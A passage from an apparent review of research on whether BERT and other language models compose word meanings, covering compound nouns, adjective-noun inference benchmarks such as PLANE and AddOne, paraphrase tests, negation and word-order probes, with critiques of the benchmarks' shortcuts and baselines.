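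Fixed word vectors had done well at predicting such ratings. Cordeiro and colleagues (2019) joined each compound into a single token in the training text, so that "flea_market" got its own vector. They then compared this vector with one composed from the vectors of "flea" and "market". The similarity between the two vectors had a rank correlation of 0.726 with the ratings. The method works because it learns the compound's vector independently of its parts, which BERT does not do. The best earlier result from BERT without outside knowledge such as synonyms was 0.37, from comparing a compound's vector in a sentence with its vector in isolation.

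Miletic and Schulte im Walde suspected that researchers were using BERT badly. They tried 41,496 ways of computing a score for 280 English compounds, varying the layers, the vectors compared and the number of example sentences. The best reached 0.706, about the same as the fixed vectors, and the worst gave -0.649. The last four layers, a common choice in earlier work, never exceeded 0.248, and the weakest settings all used the CLS vector. The best settings used only the first layer and up to 1,000 sentences per compound, and compared each noun with the average of the surrounding words. Much of BERT's earlier deficit therefore came from the choice of layers and of which vectors to compare.

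The figure of 0.706 is somewhat optimistic, because the best setting was chosen using the same 280 compounds on which it was scored. The same method did worse on the German compounds of Miletić and colleagues. Its best correlations there, 0.433 for the head and 0.332 for the modifier, were well below the 0.590 and 0.490 that vectors built from co-occurrence counts had reached.

Even a high correlation here would not show that BERT composes. Sentences about flea markets mention stalls, bargains and second-hand furniture, and have little to do with insects. A low similarity between "flea" and its context is therefore a good sign that the word isn't meant literally, and detecting it requires only word content. The first layer's success fits this explanation, because the tokens have exchanged information only once by then.

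Other studies disagree about which layer works best and how BERT compares with fixed vectors. The best results in *A Psycholinguistic Analysis of BERT's Representations of Compounds* came from later layers, though its compounds were written as one word. *The aftermath of compounds* (2025) found that BERT matched human ratings of English compounds better than GloVe, but it tested only one contextual model and one set of fixed vectors. To make such comparisons fairer, *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* proposes rescaling similarities so that the similarity expected between random items becomes the lower bound.

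### The relation between the two nouns

Besides judging how literal a compound is, a reader has to supply the relation between its nouns. As with "water body", the wording of "kitchen chair" and "brick house" leaves this relation unstated (the chair is located in a kitchen, the house is made of brick). Ormerod, Martínez del Rincón and Devereux (2024), in *How Is a "Kitchen Chair" like a "Farm Horse"?*, tested whether the vectors encode this relation.

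Their first dataset has 300 compounds in groups of five, arranged so that a shared word does not indicate a shared relation. In one group, "mountain breeze" shares a word and a relation (located in) with "kitchen breeze" and "mountain cabin", but only a word with "storm breeze" and "mountain magazine". If a model's vectors reflect the relation, "mountain breeze" should be closer to the first two than to the last two. The English models showed this pattern only weakly, and the highest correlation, for RoBERTa, was about 0.2.

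Ormerod and colleagues then compared two ways of presenting the nouns. In one, the model processed them together, as in "They are war riots". In the other, it processed "It is a war" and "They are riots" separately, and the researchers averaged the two nouns' vectors. Averaging is the same as addition up to a scaling factor, so any advantage of the first method must come from the nouns' effect on each other's vectors. Processing the nouns together gave better results in most layers of RoBERTa, DistilRoBERTa (a smaller model trained to imitate RoBERTa) and BERT.

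A more detailed test used 60 compounds for which 34 people had rated how well 18 possible relations fit, so each compound had a list of 18 numbers. A linear probe was trained on 58 compounds to predict these lists from the compounds' vectors, then tested on matching the remaining two compounds to their lists, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. Reading the nouns together helped in every layer of RoBERTa, DistilRoBERTa and XLNet, and in all but the first layer of BERT, which gained the least of the four. In a related comparison on the same data, BERT did nearly as well when the nouns came from separate sentences as when it read them together, presumably because it had learned which relations each noun usually takes part in.

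The probe's mistakes also show the influence of single words. Its predictions for "construction equipment" resembled the correct answer for "steel equipment" and vice versa, as if it had learned something about "equipment" in general. It wrongly predicted that breakfast sugar is derived from breakfast.

Ormerod and colleagues say that their findings conflict to some extent with those of Yu and Ettinger, who found little evidence of composition in the same kinds of model. Both findings can hold if the relation occupies only a few dimensions, which a probe can detect but cosine similarity largely misses. But the datasets are small, and the 1,770 pairs in the probe test all come from 60 compounds.

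The models do better when they read the two words together, so they use more than the relations that "kitchen" and "chair" each tend to have. They may still have stored the relation for a common phrase such as "kitchen chair".

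## Inference tests on adjective-noun phrases

Understanding a phrase also means knowing what follows from it. A red car is a car, but a fake gun is usually not a gun. Inference tests ask a model to draw such conclusions. They are stricter than similarity tests because inference has a direction. Every white rabbit is a rabbit, but most rabbits are not white, while the cosine between "white rabbit" and "rabbit" is the same in both directions. Word overlap is not enough to find the answer either, because "red car" overlaps with "car" as much as "fake gun" does with "gun".

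In *Most babies are little and most problems are huge* (2016), Pavlick and Callison-Burch pointed out that researchers had mostly judged adjective-noun vectors by overall similarity and had not tested what the phrases imply. Inference tests can still have shortcuts, because if the correct answer for phrases with "fake" is nearly always "no", a model can answer without processing the noun. A high score is evidence of composition only if the correct answers depend on both words.

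### Three classes of adjective

Semanticists often treat a noun's meaning as the set of things it applies to and classify adjectives by how they change that set. Potts, in *Adjectives and semantic composition*, calls an adjective intersective if combining it with a noun always gives the overlap of the adjective's set and the noun's set, as "brown cow" gives the things that are both brown and cows. An adjective is subsective if the combination always gives a subset of the noun's set. Intersective adjectives also meet this condition, but PLANE, the benchmark by Bertolini, Weeds and Weir, reserves "subsective" for adjectives like "small" that have no fixed set of their own. Its third class, intensional adjectives, includes "fake", "former" and "possible", which can form phrases that apply to things outside the noun's set.

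The table lists PLANE's three inference patterns and adds "fake gun" to the two earlier examples. The carry-over inference keeps the adjective and replaces the noun with a broader term.

| Inference | "Red car" (intersective) | "Small elephant" (subsective) | "Fake gun" (intensional) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | It is a car: yes | It is an elephant: yes | It is a gun: no |
| Category | It is a vehicle: yes | It is an animal: yes | It is a weapon: no |
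| Carry-over | It is a red vehicle: yes | It is a small animal: no | It is a fake weapon: yes |

The answers for intersective adjectives follow from set theory. If $A$ is the set of red things, $N$ the cars and $H$ the vehicles, then $N \subseteq H$ gives

$$A \cap N \subseteq N \subseteq H \qquad \text{and} \qquad A \cap N \subseteq A \cap H.$$

For "small", let $f(N)$ be the set of small members of $N$. The noun and category inferences hold because $f(N) \subseteq N \subseteq H$. But $f(N)$ may not be a subset of $f(H)$, since people judge a small elephant against other elephants and a small animal against animals in general.

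The correct answers for intensional adjectives are partly a matter of convention. A fake gun could be some other kind of weapon even if it is not a gun. Bertolini and colleagues accept that a former president may well be a politician, but they mark the inference as "no" because it does not follow from the words alone. They also test these adjectives only with the noun's next broader term, because a much broader term can make the inference valid, as an alleged thief is certainly a person.

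The adjective-noun phrases come from Wikipedia and the broader terms from WordNet. The answers were generated automatically from the rules in the table. The dataset has 312 adjectives, about 7,800 nouns and 1.9 million items. It includes only nouns that occur with adjectives of all three classes, so that the noun alone would not reveal the answer.

This control limits what PLANE can test, because every answer depends only on the adjective's class and the kind of inference. A model can therefore get a perfect score while ignoring what the noun means. It still has to combine two pieces of information, since "small" leads to "yes" for two inferences and "no" for the third, but it does not have to work out what "small" means for an elephant. PLANE even marks the step from "small mouse" to "small animal" as "no", although anyone who knows how big mice are would accept it.

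### Where people disagree with the rules

The rules for intensional adjectives also conflict with human judgements. In *So-Called Non-Subsective Adjectives*, Pavlick and Callison-Burch deleted 60 such adjectives from ten news sentences each and asked five people whether the shorter sentence followed from the original. For adjectives like "alleged" and "expected", which leave open whether the noun applies, the majority answered "yes" in 80% of cases. For example, a plan to deal with an expected surge in unemployment is also a plan to deal with a surge in unemployment.

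Judgements about adjectives like "fake" and "mock" varied with the noun. People accepted that someone who took part in a mock debate took part in a debate, but not that a prisoner subjected to a mock execution had been executed. A mock debate still contains arguments, but nobody is killed in a mock execution. These judgements are about whole sentences, and Pavlick and Callison-Burch caution that a statement can be true of both a fake ID and an ID even if a fake ID is not really an ID.

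Ross, Davidson and Kim (2024), in *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?*, also cite evidence from direct questions that a counterfeit dollar bill is typically not a dollar bill, but a fake watch is typically a watch. They conclude that PLANE's task "may be ill-defined", because the same adjective can license different inferences depending on the noun and the context. Linguists have not settled how such adjectives combine with nouns, and *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* (2025) cites at least four accounts. A model's score on PLANE's intensional items therefore measures agreement with a rule that people often break. The intersective and subsective items are more reliable, apart from cases like the small mouse.

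### Prompting with two solved examples

Bertolini and colleagues first tested pretrained encoders on the task without further training. They gave each model two solved examples and a third sentence with a blank. For instance, the examples might be "A big car is a good example of a car" and "A big car is a poor example of a big vehicle", and the model had to fill the blank in "A big car is a ___ example of a vehicle". Other versions used a second sentence template and different answer words, either "true" and "false" or "positive" and "negative". The solved examples always covered the two inferences that were not being tested.

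The six models tested were BERT and RoBERTa in two sizes each, DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa. Their average F1 scores, which penalise both missed and wrong answers, ranged from 52.6 to 61.9 out of 100. The standard deviations across wordings were between 37 and 43, so the choice of template and answer words could change a result greatly. Without solved examples, the averages were between 4 and 25.

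The scores by adjective class suggest that the models mostly repeated the answer in the examples. For "red", every answer is "yes", so copying always works. For "small", the carry-over question follows two examples with the answer "yes", and copying gives the wrong answer. The other two questions about "small" follow one "yes" and one "no", so copying is right only about half the time. The pattern for "fake" is the same, with "yes" and "no" swapped. If the three inferences are equally common, a model that copies gets 100% of the intersective items right and about a third of the items in each of the other classes, which averages to 56%.

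The table compares some of the models' results with those of this strategy and of two that always give the same answer. The strategies' figures are shares of correct answers and the models' are F1 scores, so the two are only roughly comparable.

| Strategy or model | Intersective | Subsective | Intensional | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the examples | 100 | 33 | 33 | 56 |
| Always "yes" | 100 | 67 | 33 | 67 |
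| Always "no" | 0 | 33 | 67 | 33 |
| BERT-base, two examples | 69.9 | 40.1 | 59.3 | 56.5 |
| RoBERTa-large, two examples | 99.4 | 41.4 | 44.8 | 61.9 |
| RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI | 17.1 | 24.1 | 57.4 | 32.8 |
| RoBERTa trained on Adversarial NLI | 90.3 | 58.8 | 31.1 | 60.0 |
| RoBERTa trained on AddOne | 35.9 | 32.2 | 25.5 | 31.2 |

RoBERTa-large's results are close to the copier's. Bertolini and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the individual questions. When both examples had the same answer, the models tended to repeat it, regardless of what they might have stored about the adjective.

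### Transfer from sentence inference

The last three rows of the table come from their second experiment. They took two RoBERTa models that other researchers had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and fine-tuned a third themselves on AddOne. They then tested all three on pairs of phrases, such as "red car" and "vehicle", instead of sentences. MultiNLI and Adversarial NLI are general collections of sentence pairs. Pavlick and Callison-Burch built AddOne, whose pairs differ by a single adjective.

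The training did not transfer well. The MultiNLI model scored much as if it always answered "no", and the Adversarial NLI model scored much as if it always answered "yes". The Adversarial NLI model's higher average (60, against 32.8) is therefore no evidence that it understood adjective classes better.

The AddOne model mostly chose a third answer, "neutral", which sentence-inference models use when a conclusion may or may not be true. PLANE has only two answers, and its "no" includes unknown cases. "Neutral" is a sensible answer to whether a small elephant is a small animal, but Bertolini and colleagues appear to have counted it as a mistake. If so, the scoring partly explains the model's low score, though "neutral" is still wrong for whether a red car is a car.

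The poor transfer may also reflect a difference between the tasks. By PLANE's rules, "Japanese economy" implies "economy". But a reader who learns that a US president will speak about the Japanese economy may not accept that he will speak about "the economy", which in that context suggests the American one. A model trained on sentences learns to use such context, which PLANE's bare phrases lack.

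### Fine-tuning on PLANE and the subword leak

In the third experiment, Bertolini and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on PLANE itself. They made five splits, each with about 60,000 training items and 2,000 test items, according to Hugging Face's *PLANE Out-of-Distribution Sets*. No adjective, noun or broader term appeared in both parts of a split. After one pass through the training data, BERT averaged 85% accuracy on the test items, with a standard deviation of 5 points. When they repeated the experiment using only carry-over inferences, so that the form of the question could not help, accuracy was 86%.

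Models scored nearly perfectly on an easier split, in which the training and test sets could share words but not combinations of them. This is unsurprising, since a model that has learned the class of "small" from one set of nouns needs no further information to handle the word with other nouns.

The harder split requires BERT to identify the class of an adjective that did not appear in fine-tuning. Bertolini and colleagues think that subwords helped, because a tokenizer can split an unseen adjective into pieces that also occur in training. For example, if it splits a rare nationality adjective into a stem and the ending "ese", and the training set has other adjectives with that ending, the model can predict that the new one is intersective.

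They compared accuracy with the share of test items that contained split words, separately for each class. Several patterns could have given BERT clues:

- In the main experiment, no subsective adjective was split. An unsplit adjective was therefore a hint that the answer pattern for "small" applied.
- Intersective items contained split words most often, and only 7% to 10% of the pieces in their adjectives also occurred in nouns or broader terms. Those pieces could identify the class.
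- For intensional adjectives, accuracy rose with the share of split words. In the carry-over experiment these adjectives used only 33 different pieces, few enough for a model to learn them individually.

Suppose that a carry-over test has equal numbers of intersective and subsective items, and that the tokenizer splits half of the intersective adjectives and none of the subsective ones. A model that answers "yes" when the adjective is split and "no" otherwise would get 75% right without any information about what the words mean.

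The evidence is only correlational, with five splits for each class, and Bertolini and colleagues did not remove the clue and test again. They could have used only single-token adjectives, or kept subwords, not just words, separate between training and testing. Without such a control, the 85% shows that BERT can learn to sort unfamiliar adjectives in this dataset, but not how much of the sorting depends on meaning.

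They also consider whether BERT already had the information from pretraining, and find this unlikely because the prompted models did badly. This inference is weak because the prompted models mostly copied, which would hide any knowledge of adjectives they had, and fine-tuning might have made that knowledge usable.

### Adjective classes in BERT's vectors

Some evidence suggests that pretraining teaches BERT something about adjective classes. *Systematic polysemy in adjective-noun combination in contextual word embeddings* (Goodale and Mascarenhas) compares an adjective's vectors in sentences that differ only in the noun, such as "Robert is a skilled surgeon" and "Robert is a skilled carpenter". "French" means the same thing whether it describes a surgeon or a carpenter, while "skilled" means something different for each. In BERT and RoBERTa, the vectors of adjectives like "French" changed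 least with the noun, and those of "tall", "skilled" and "alleged" changed progressively more. Changing the person's name instead of the noun removed the differences between classes.

To test whether the noun changes the adjective in a regular way, they trained linear probes to predict the adjective's final vector. One probe received only the adjective's input vector, and the other also received the noun's. In BERT-base, adding the noun's vector raised the cosine between the predicted and actual vectors by 0.004 for adjectives like "French" and by 0.024 for adjectives like "skilled". Both gains are tiny, but linguistic theory also predicts a larger gain for adjectives like "skilled".

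The result did not extend to new nouns. Goodale and Mascarenhas generated artificial input vectors that resembled those of nouns but matched no real word. With these, the probe that used the noun did worse than the other probe for every class of adjective in BERT and RoBERTa. It still did slightly better for "skilled" and "alleged" in a DistilRoBERTa model with extra training on paraphrases. BERT may have learned how particular nouns affect particular adjectives without learning a general rule, or a linear probe may be too simple to capture the rule.

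*Montague semantics and modifier consistency measurement in neural language models* (Carvalho, Manino and colleagues, 2022) found no significant difference between adjective classes. It tested whether a phrase's vector is closer to the vectors of its two words than those vectors are to each other. Carvalho and colleagues expected this for intersective adjectives, but all the classes tended to show it. Averaging two vectors produces this result for any phrase, whether "red car" or "fake gun", because the average lies between them. Carvalho and colleagues added comparisons between phrases to correct for this. Their measure uses one vector for the whole phrase, while Goodale and Mascarenhas examined the adjective's own vector, so a small class difference could appear in one study and not in the other.

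### Adjectives that add nothing

Most of PLANE's questions go from a phrase to something more general, while AddOne's go from a noun to a more specific phrase. Each AddOne item pairs a sentence with a copy that has one adjective inserted, and the question is whether the longer sentence follows from the shorter one. The answer is "yes" when "beach" becomes "sandy beach", because beaches are usually sandy, or when an attack that killed 12 civilians becomes a "deadly attack". The answer is usually "no", as when "car" becomes "red car", because a car need not be red.

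Unlike in PLANE, whether an inference holds here can depend on the noun. Pavlick and Callison-Burch found that people readily conclude that someone with a baby has a little baby, but that someone with control does not have little control. They collected 5,560 such sentence pairs from news, image captions, online debates and fiction, with three human judgements for each. The adjective-noun combinations in the 387 test pairs do not occur in the training set, although the separate words can.

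Apidianaki and Garí Soler (2021), in *ALL Dolphins Are Intelligent and SOME Are Friendly*, fine-tuned BERT on AddOne. Their classifier took as input the token vectors of the noun in the original sentence and the adjective in the longer one. The model got 91.2% of the test pairs right, compared with 87.3% for the best earlier neural network and 93.3% for people. The published rates imply that BERT correctly identified 39 of the 57 pairs in which the adjective adds nothing, and wrongly put 16 other pairs in that category.

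A much simpler method, which gives each adjective its most common answer in training and ignores the noun and the sentence, does as well as BERT, with 92.2% accuracy. This lookup finds 32 of the 57 pairs and makes only 5 false identifications. BERT must therefore have found at least seven pairs that the lookup missed, perhaps by using the noun, but it also made 11 more false identifications than the lookup. A fairer test of composition would score only the pairs whose answer differs from the adjective's usual one, all of which the lookup would get wrong.

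Results depended heavily on the read-out. A classifier on the CLS vector, the usual choice for sentence pairs, answered "yes" to every item and got 14.7% right. Apidianaki and Garí Soler conclude that this standard method does not suit AddOne, but their selection procedure may have contributed to the result. They chose the learning rate by the F1 score on "yes" items, which is about 0.26 for a classifier that always answers "yes" and zero for one that always answers "no". If training failed at every learning rate, this criterion would favour the classifier that always answers "yes", even though it is less accurate.

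They also tested BERT on adjectives it had not seen in fine-tuning. BERT had to decide whether a property is typical of a noun, as red is of strawberries. It was right on 69.7% of 1,566 phrases, half of them typical, against about 50% for guessing. Because the adjectives were new, BERT could not have memorised a label for each one. The result is therefore better evidence that BERT uses the noun, though it could also have relied on an adjective's similarity to others that are usually typical. Word prediction gave weaker results. When BERT filled the blank in sentences such as "___ bananas are healthy", its ranking of "all", "most" and "some" mainly followed how common these words are in text.

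### Task scores and internal representations in text generators

Dhar and colleagues (2026) compared answers and probes in text generators, using both PLANE and AddOne. They tested 12 models: a base model, an instruction-tuned version and a larger model from each of four families (LLaMA 2, Code Llama, Qwen2.5-Coder and Gemma 2). The models date from 2023 and 2024, half are specialised for programming, and the largest has 14 billion parameters. They are far behind the strongest systems of late 2026, so their scores don't show what those systems can do.

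The 12 models scored between 33.3 and 42.7 out of 100 on PLANE and between 12.6 and 78.5 on AddOne, where instruction-tuned versions often did much worse than their base models. The probes gave much steadier results, so Dhar and colleagues conclude that the models reliably encode compositional information but do not consistently use it to answer.

The task scores look less like failed composition than like a fixed answer. Dhar and colleagues use a weighted F1 score, which averages the F1 for "yes" and for "no" according to how common each answer is. If a model always gives an answer that is correct for a share $p$ of the items, its score is

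$$F = p \cdot \frac{2p}{1 + p}.$$

When the two answers are equally common, a model that always gives the same one scores 33.33, the exact score of five of the 12 models on PLANE. On AddOne, always answering "no" is right for 330 of 387 pairs and scores 78.49, which is the exact score of three models and the highest in the study. Always answering "yes" would score 3.8. The drop from 78.0 for LLaMA 2 to 18.0 for its instruction-tuned version therefore probably reflects a shift from habitually answering "no" towards answering "yes" rather than a loss of ability.

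The objections to fine-tuned BERT also apply to the probes. A probe trained on AddOne can reach 92% accuracy by learning the usual answer for each adjective. The PLANE data appear to be one of the splits in which subwords can leak the class. Beating a random baseline on these datasets shows that the vectors contain information about the adjective, but not that the models have combined it with the noun.

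Dhar and colleagues' third test, COMPCOMB, has 45 triples such as "coat", "trenchcoat" and "turncoat". The model must recognise that a trenchcoat is closer to a coat than a turncoat is. Scores ranged from 45% to 96%, but each triple counts for more than two percentage points, and a model that has stored the word "turncoat" does not need to compose anything.

Because a model's answers may not reflect the information that probes find in it, BERT's poor results with prompts do not show that it lacks information about adjectives, and a successful probe does not show that it uses this information to predict words. Goodale and Mascarenhas likewise warn that vectors that match linguistic theory may play no part in inference.

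The results for generators also do not carry over directly to encoders, because a generator's vector for "fake" in "fake gun" cannot take "gun" into account. Repeating the comparison on BERT or a newer encoder would require masked-word answers and probes on the same items, with the adjective's usual answer as a baseline for both. No such study seems to have been published.

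## Sentence tests: swapped words and held-out combinations

A test of whether a model composes the meaning of a sentence has to rule out success based on the individual words alone. One way is to keep the words and change their arrangement, as the AB-BA pairs do for phrases. Another is to fine-tune the model on some combinations and test it on others. Encoders have passed and failed tests of both kinds, but several of these passes and failures have simpler explanations than the presence or absence of composition.

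### Paraphrases and non-paraphrases with the same words

"Flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" have the same words but different meanings. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, found that such pairs are rare in the usual training data for paraphrase classifiers. Only about 1,000 of the 400,000 pairs in Quora Question Pairs have identical words, and 80% of those are paraphrases. A classifier trained on this set can therefore learn to treat any two sentences with the same words as paraphrases.

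A program creates the missing pairs by swapping words. It tags each word or phrase in a sentence by type, such as adjective or place name, and refills each slot with an item of the same type from the same sentence. A language model scores how probable each new sentence is, and the program discards any that are much less probable than the original. For example, it turns "Can a bad person become good?" into "Can a good person become bad?"

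Most swaps change the meaning. People judged 67% of the swapped Quora pairs and 88% of the swapped Wikipedia pairs to be non-paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues therefore also made paraphrases by translating Wikipedia sentences into German and back, which tends to move or replace a few words but keep the meaning. Five people judged each pair, and the researchers kept only pairs on which at least four agreed. Paraphrases make up 31.3% of the final 12,665 Quora pairs and 44.2% of the 65,401 Wikipedia pairs.

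BERT fine-tuned on ordinary Quora pairs scored 90.5% on ordinary test pairs but only 33.5% on the Quora pairs in PAWS, where a classifier that always answered "yes" would score about 31%. When Zhang and colleagues added about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data, BERT's PAWS score rose to 85.0%, with no loss on the ordinary pairs. A baseline that represents a sentence only by its words and pairs of neighbouring words rose from 29.0% to 30.0% with the same added data. On the Wikipedia pairs, BERT scored 90.4%. The baseline scored 55.8%, the same as always answering "no" would if the test set has the same balance of answers as the full set.

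BERT could not have reached these scores just by noticing that words had moved, because words move in the paraphrases too. For example, "In 1953, the team also toured in Australia" means the same as "The team also toured in Australia in 1953". But most of the ability that PAWS measures can come from the labelled pairs rather than from BERT's pretraining. Zhang and colleagues also trained DIIN, a network with 590,000 parameters that uses fixed GloVe word vectors, and it scored 83.8% on the Quora pairs and 88.6% on the Wikipedia pairs. BERT, which has over 100 million parameters, scored only one or two points higher.

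### The swap-distance shortcut

Yu and Ettinger (2021), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Composition in Transformers*, fine-tuned five encoders on the Quora part of PAWS and found that this hardly helped them on two-word phrases. They suspected that the models had learned a shortcut, namely how far a word had moved. They measured the distance as

$$d = \frac{|i_1 - i_2|}{\max(l_1, l_2)},$$

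where $i_1$ and $i_2$ are the positions of the first swapped word in the two sentences, and $l_1$ and $l_2$ are the sentences' lengths. In one of their examples, the word "specific" moves four places and the longer sentence has 14 tokens, so $d$ is about 0.29. Pairs with a small $d$ tended to be paraphrases and pairs with a large $d$ tended not to be.

A linear classifier that received only this number got 71.34% of the test pairs right. BERT got 80.13% and RoBERTa 90.81%. (BERT's score is lower than the 85.0% that Zhang and colleagues reported because Yu and Ettinger did not train on the ordinary Quora pairs as well.)

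The shortcut is weaker than the comparison with BERT suggests. Always answering "no" would score about 69% if the 677 test pairs have the same balance of labels as the full Quora part. The distance then adds about 2.6 points, or 18 pairs, which is within the sampling error. RoBERTa leads the linear classifier by more than 19 points, so it must use other information.

Yu and Ettinger also found that the fine-tuned models answered "no" more often as the swap distance grew. This is weak evidence for the shortcut, because a model that got every pair right would show the same pattern. However, some pairs contain several swaps and the formula counts only one, so the classifier's score may underestimate the strength of the full cue. Testing the models on a version of PAWS in which paraphrases and non-paraphrases had the same swap distances would show how much their success depends on this cue.

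### Who served whom

Word-prediction tests need no fine-tuning, so they avoid the problem of what a model learns from it. Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, took test sentences from experiments on human readers. One set has 44 pairs of sentences with the final verb missing. In one pair, the first sentence describes a restaurant owner who forgot which customer the waitress had ___, and the second swaps "customer" and "waitress", so that the customer acts on the waitress.

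People often complete the first sentence with "served", but that word fits the second badly. Both sentences contain the same words, so a model that ignored word order would give "served" the same probability in each.

BERT-base gave the verb a higher probability in the right sentence than in the reversed one in 75.0% of cases, and BERT-large did so in 86.4%. When Ettinger counted only differences above 0.01, the figures fell to 31.8% and 43.2%. Among people, the average difference between the two sentences was 0.233, so Ettinger concludes that the reversal affects BERT's predictions, but less than it affects people's.

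The 0.01 threshold may be too strict for some items. If BERT gave a verb a probability of 0.008 in the right sentence and 0.001 in the reversed one, the verb would be eight times as likely in the right sentence, but the item would still fail. Many of these sentences have no obvious completion even for people, which spreads the probability over many verbs and makes small differences likely.

BERT's guesses reveal more about how it uses the two nouns. Ettinger replaced one noun or both with "one" or "other" and checked whether the verb people preferred was still among BERT's top five guesses:

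| Context | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 27.3% | 37.5% |
| Without the object noun | 26.1% | 18.2% |
| Without the subject noun | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Without either | 18.2% | 14.8% |

BERT-base does nearly as well with one noun as with two, which fits a model that associates waitresses with serving and makes little use of the customer. BERT-large loses about half its accuracy when either noun is missing, so it seems to combine them. In a sentence about a girl and a bear, BERT-base predicted "killed" whichever of the two was the subject, whereas BERT-large predicted it only for the bear. But both models still ranked "served" first for the waitress whom the customer had ___, although they gave it a much lower probability than with the nouns the other way round (0.6 lower in BERT-large). Ettinger attributes such failures to weak knowledge of events or of what the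 roles imply, because the models clearly distinguish the two orders.

With so few items, the ranking of models is unreliable. Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky (2023), in *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story*, used GPT-3 to extend the set to 1,500 sentences and tested 22 models. The share of sentences with the target verb among the model's top five guesses fell from 27.3% to 20.3% for BERT-base and from 55.7% to 26.1% for RoBERTa-large. RoBERTa-large was the best model on the small set, but the largest ALBERT beat it on the larger one. By their calculation, the original set had only a 26% chance of detecting a true difference between its two best models, while the larger set had a 72% chance.

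When two people filled in the blanks for 100 sentences from the larger set, they gave the target verb only 10% of the time and rarely agreed with each other. Most of these sentences have many good completions, so a low score means little. The larger set also could not replace Ettinger's comparison of the two orders, because in some of its pairs both sentences have the same target verb.

### Negation

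A similar test checks whether BERT combines "not" with the rest of a sentence. In every one of Ettinger's affirmative items, such as "A robin is a ___", both sizes of BERT gave the true word ("bird") a higher probability than a false one ("tree"). They always favoured the same word in the negated versions, such as "A robin is not a ___", where "tree" is the true answer.

BERT did much better on eight negative sentences that people might plausibly say, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ___". BERT-base gave the true word a higher probability than the false one in seven of them, and BERT-large did so in all eight. Ettinger thinks this is simply because such statements are more frequent in the pretraining text. BERT-large's top two predictions for "quitting is very ___" support this explanation, since they were "difficult" and "easy", which cannot both be right.

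BERT is trained to predict what people write, and almost nobody writes "A robin is not a tree". Its failure on these sentences therefore shows that its predictions don't reflect whether a sentence is true, but its vectors may still contain the effect of "not". A classifier trained on the vectors would test this more directly.

Shivagunde and colleagues also extended this set and concluded that earlier work may have underestimated BERT. They measured how often a model's first guess changes when "not" is added. BERT-base's guess changed in 16.7% of the original 18 pairs, 53.5% of 770 new pairs made from a template, and 35.9% of 750 made with GPT-3. The new sets are large enough to make their figures fairly precise. But the measure counts any change as a success, even if the new guess is wrong. In Ettinger's results, BERT-large's first guess was "bird" for "A robin is a ___" and "robin" for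 "A robin is not a ___". This counts as sensitivity to negation, although "A robin is not a robin" is false. The larger sets therefore show that adding "not" changes BERT's guess more often than the small set suggested, but they don't show that the new guesses are correct.

### When BERT uses word order

BERT distinguishes subjects from objects, as the role-reversal results imply, but in most sentences it could do so without word order. The words "chef", "onion" and "chopped" are enough to guess who did the chopping. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, argue that this redundancy explains why several other studies had found that scrambling text affected language models surprisingly little. They studied sentences in which the words alone suggest the wrong subject and object.

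They trained a separate probe for each layer of BERT-base to tell whether a noun's vector belonged to a subject or an object, using 864 nouns of each kind from grammatically annotated text. One more probe received only the fixed word vector, before BERT adds any information about position. If this probe classified a noun's role correctly, they called the noun typical for its role, as "chef" is for a subject.

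For typical nouns, the probes were accurate at every layer. For atypical ones, such as inanimate subjects, the probes predicted the wrong role in the early layers and the right one only after the middle layers. Averaging over all nouns would have hidden this, because most nouns are typical and overall accuracy was high from the earliest layers.

They then swapped subjects and objects to produce sentences like "The onion chopped the chef". Each swapped sentence has the same words as its original, so only word order shows which noun is the subject and which is the object. In the higher layers, the probes classified the nouns correctly in both versions.

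A model might do this by a crude rule, such as treating whichever noun comes earlier as the subject. To check, Papadimitriou and colleagues shuffled words locally, moving none more than two places. Nouns at the start of a sentence stayed near the start, but the exact word order around the verb was lost. Probes trained and tested on these sentences did no better than chance on atypical nouns, which rules out a rule based on rough position. The test does not rule out a rule such as "the noun just before the verb is the subject", although the natural sentences in the treebanks are varied enough that this rule would sometimes fail.

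The results help to reconcile the sentence tests with the phrase tests, in which vectors followed word content. Phrase vectors averaged from the first layer or so matched human ratings best on the full BiRD set, and at that depth the vector of "onion" still mostly reflects what onions usually do. The phrase tests also compare single vectors for whole phrases, whereas a noun's grammatical role can be read from that noun's own vector. Knowing that the onion is the subject gives only part of the meaning of "The onion chopped the chef", and the probes can't show whether BERT also works out what would have happened to the chef.

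### Similarity ratings for rearranged sentences

Vectors for whole sentences seem to retain much less of this information. James Fodor (not the philosopher who wrote with Pylyshyn) and colleagues collected similarity ratings from about 500 people for 2,800 pairs of sentences. In 1,065 of the pairs, shared words are a good guide to similarity. In the other 1,735, the researchers tried to separate word overlap from similarity by swapping two to four elements of a sentence, as in "The professor asked the student for help" and "The student asked the professor for help", or by keeping the core of a sentence and adding modifiers. "The plane crashed in the desert" shares few words with a version that has a cargo plane, a rocky desert, an oasis and night-time, but people rate the two as similar.

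The table gives the rank correlation between the ratings and each model's cosine similarities. SentBERT here is a sentence encoder with extra training on paired sentences, and DefSent is RoBERTa-large fine-tuned to match words with their dictionary definitions.

| Model | Ordinary pairs | Rearranged and modified pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average of fixed word vectors | 0.800 | -0.291 |
| SentBERT | 0.866 | 0.145 |
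| OpenAI embeddings | 0.890 | 0.184 |
| DefSent | 0.868 | 0.494 |
| Parser with fixed word vectors | 0.652 | 0.647 |

The second group consists mostly of 914 swapped pairs, which have nearly the same words but different meanings, and 679 modified pairs, which share fewer words but have similar meanings. A model that counts shared words ranks the two kinds backwards, which is why the average of word vectors has a negative correlation. SentBERT's correlation of 0.145 is therefore a poor match to human judgement but well above what word content alone would give.

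The model in the last row uses a parser to label the parts of each sentence, then compares agent with agent, verb with verb and so on. It does equally well on both groups, which suggests that people's ratings follow these roles. The researchers helped the model by correcting the parser's mistakes by hand, but it still does worse than all the encoders on ordinary pairs.

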